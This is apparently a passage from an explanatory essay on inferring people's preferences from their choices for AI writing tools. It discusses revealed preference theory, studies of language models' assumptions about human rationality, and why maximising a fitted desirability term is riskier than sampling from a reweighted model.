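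People may also make mistakes because they are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the goals of someone whose choices start out poor and improve. They prove guarantees for some methods in this situation and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. When a writer is new to an autocomplete tool, the first weeks of the log may be weak evidence of what they want from the tool.

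In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the list of biases with a general principle, resource rationality, which assumes that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, as in the costly-attention account of the reweighting formula. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Under this assumption, decisions people make after longer thought are better evidence of what they want.

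Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this principle may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. It makes the anti-rational reading implausible, since nobody would sensibly spend effort finding their worst option. But it does so by adding a normative assumption, which the theorem requires. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered a related idea, that people's biases made sense in their ancestors' environment. They objected that it would be extremely hard to apply, and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

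### Estimating wants and mistakes together

An analyst can estimate mistakes and preferences from the same choices, instead of assuming the mistakes in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for three open language models. Each model played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner. The preferences were weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between the two, and the environment. Five other numbers described imperfect choice: the precision, how much the player discounted later rounds, how often it planned only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it chose at random.

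The researchers gave the models 23 personas, each with intended preference weights. The joint fit predicted held-out choices better than a fit that kept the weights at their intended values. It also generally did better than one that assumed almost perfect planning. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at between 0.87 and 0.92 across the three games.

The estimates for individual personas could still be far off. One persona cared only about the environment, so its environmental weight should have been 1, but the average estimates in the three games were 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely in the game with the lowest estimate, or the fit may have attributed some of their environmental concern to something else. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.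 A player that contributes little to a common fund, for instance, may care little about its partner or may not be looking far enough ahead.

When two explanations fit about equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior. Abels and colleagues used priors that favour careful planning and precise choice, so their method tends to attribute an odd choice to an unusual preference rather than to a mistake. They also didn't allow the precision to be negative, which excludes the anti-rational reading. These are reasonable normative assumptions, but an analyst who expected short-sighted players could infer different preferences from the same games.

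### Assumptions from language models

People often write about what others want and where they go wrong, so a language model trained on that text has learned many of the assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Given a description of a chess game, it can infer that a weak move was a mistake if the player was competing for a large prize, or that the move may have been deliberate if the opponent was the player's young daughter. An analyst could therefore give a language model the log and a description of the writer's circumstances, and ask which accepts probably reflect what the writer wanted.

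Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar role for language models, which seem to have a rough grasp of concepts people use to evaluate things, such as beauty or helpfulness. They would build that knowledge into a more structured model of human decisions, because they think language models alone would be poor models of people.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They asked language models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were much less rational, but their correlation with people's choices also fell, from 0.61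 to 0.48.

They also repeated an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp on inferring preferences. Participants see which group of sweets somebody chose and which groups that person passed over, and rank 47 such decisions by how strongly each suggests that the person likes one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. The human rankings are themselves close to those derived by assuming that others choose rationally, although people often don't.

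A language model may therefore supply the assumptions that people use, along with their errors. If it assumes that Alice acts sensibly, it will infer from her delay that she doesn't care about her paper. But gambles are a narrow test, and a model that overestimates how well people do arithmetic may still predict that they procrastinate. The models Liu and colleagues tested also date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, although Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people, increasingly so in recent models.

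Human assumptions also vary. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. A language model's answer will reflect some mixture of these views, and the analyst may not know which. But the analyst can ask the model to explain how it interpreted the log, then show the explanation to the writer.

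### Which wants count

Even after the analyst has corrected for every mistake in planning and choosing, it may still be unclear which of a person's wants a tool should serve. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. Judging by their choices, both have a strong desire to smoke, but the first would not endorse that desire and the second would lose it on learning the facts. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help the misinformed smoker to smoke but leaves the question open, and more data on how often the person smokes wouldn't answer it.

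Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticised the theory that people act only out of self-interest. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen saw a choice as a compromise among many considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one. People also act from commitment, which can mean choosing something they expect to leave them worse off. The story writer may dislike plot turns and include them only because of a promise to a co-author, but their fitted desirability would still be high. A tool that helps to finish this story should respect the promise, but a tool that recommends novels to the writer shouldn't infer a taste for thrillers from the plot turns.

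The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that we can't infer preferences from choices unless we also know what the person believes. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. Similarly, a writer may accept a line because they have misread it. Beck also describes a common objection that preferences defined as patterns in choices can't explain those choices. If a preference is only such a pattern, then "I chose the vegetarian dish because I prefer it" means only that I chose it because I chose it.

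Some philosophers defend the view that preferences, as economists use the term, are just patterns in choices. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that the objection about beliefs requires only a limited concession about how the theorist describes the options. On this approach, Sam chose what looked like avocado, and the preference is a pattern in choices between options described that way. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to the objection about explanation by arguing that a theory can explain choices if it brings many of them under one pattern, even if it doesn't identify what caused them.

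Beck replies that economists can keep the advantages of this view, such as independence from psychology, without accepting it. They could treat a preference as a mental state defined by its causes and effects, and ignore how the brain produces it.

If the defenders are right, the fitted term u describes a preference almost by definition, as long as the analyst describes the options as the writer saw them. But then the smoker who wishes to quit prefers smoking, and the wish doesn't affect that preference until it changes what the smoker does. The defence therefore supports using u to predict choices, but it doesn't show that satisfying u would be good for the person, or that the person would want a tool to try to satisfy it.

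A record of choices also leaves out the reasons behind them. Beck discusses Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next day to stay calm for an important meeting. To describe this with a single ranking, an analyst has to treat tea before a meeting and tea on an ordinary day as different options. The reasons are simpler and more informative than the ranking. Someone who knows them can guess that the person would happily drink decaffeinated coffee before a meeting, but the ranking doesn't include that option.

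Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values like these. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: judge the options by each value separately, combine the judgements where possible, and then decide. Sometimes people can't combine them. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may think that neither option is better, but that the two aren't equally good either. The reweighting model can't represent this, because it always ranks one option above the other or makes them exactly equal.

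Reasons also help predict wants that a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom and has never done anything that would reveal this, but anyone can predict it from the wish to stay healthy. An algorithm may infer from a woman's flu vaccination that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but it would be more useful to infer that she doesn't want the flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that learning how people's wants depend on each other would make it possible to predict many wants that their behaviour never reveals.

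### Predicting, sampling and maximising

How much these problems matter depends on how a tool uses the fitted term. The least demanding use is to predict what the person will do next. This requires only the base model and the product of b and u, so the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings all work equally well. The prediction should also include the person's mistakes, since the smoker who wishes to quit will probably smoke tomorrow.

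A tool can also generate text by sampling from the reweighted model. This again uses only the product of b and u, so an analyst with the anti-rational reading would produce the same text. The tool writes roughly as the person would, and makes their usual mistakes about as often as they do. That may be fine for a first draft, but it wouldn't help someone stop smoking. Moderate errors in u have moderate effects. If the fit overestimates u for one option by one point, with b = 1, the odds of choosing it over any other option are about 2.7 times too high.

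The most demanding use is to always choose the option with the highest u. Here the sign of u matters, because a tool that adopted the anti-rational reading would give the writer what they want least. If the fitted term includes mistakes, the tool treats them as goals. In the example of the 99 days of boring work, a tool with the wrong goal would predict the person almost perfectly and then always choose boring work for them.

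Maximising also makes rare errors common. Suppose a tool has 1,000 candidate continuations, all equally likely under the base model. The writer would find 999 of them equally good and hate the other, whose true desirability is 5 points lower. But that one combines features the writer has liked separately, so its fitted desirability is 3 points higher than the rest.

| Method | Chance of the hated continuation | Average loss in desirability |
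|---|---|---|
| Sample from the base model | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Take the best of four base-model samples | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| Sample from the reweighted model | 2% | 0.10 |
| Maximise u | 100% | 5 |

Small errors cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose all 1,000 candidates are equally good, and the errors in u follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The candidate with the highest fitted value will appear about 1.6 points better than it is, because choosing the maximum selects the largest overestimate. With a million candidates, the overestimate rises to about 2.4. Under reweighted sampling, the overestimate averages about 0.25 in both cases.

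A tool that maximises u also ignores the base model, and therefore all the wishes the person shares with others. The reader from the earlier example who enjoys wit would get a witty insult every time instead of rarely.

As de Font-Reaulx points out, the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more of a person's values it has to predict. A music player only has to estimate how much someone will like the next song. An AI that redesigned a city would affect people in thousands of ways they had never had to choose between, and the fitted term is least reliable for those outcomes.

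A tool can get some of the benefit of maximising at much lower risk by generating a few samples from the base model and choosing the one with the highest u. If it generates four samples, no continuation can be more than four times as likely as under the base model, however wrong its fitted desirability is.
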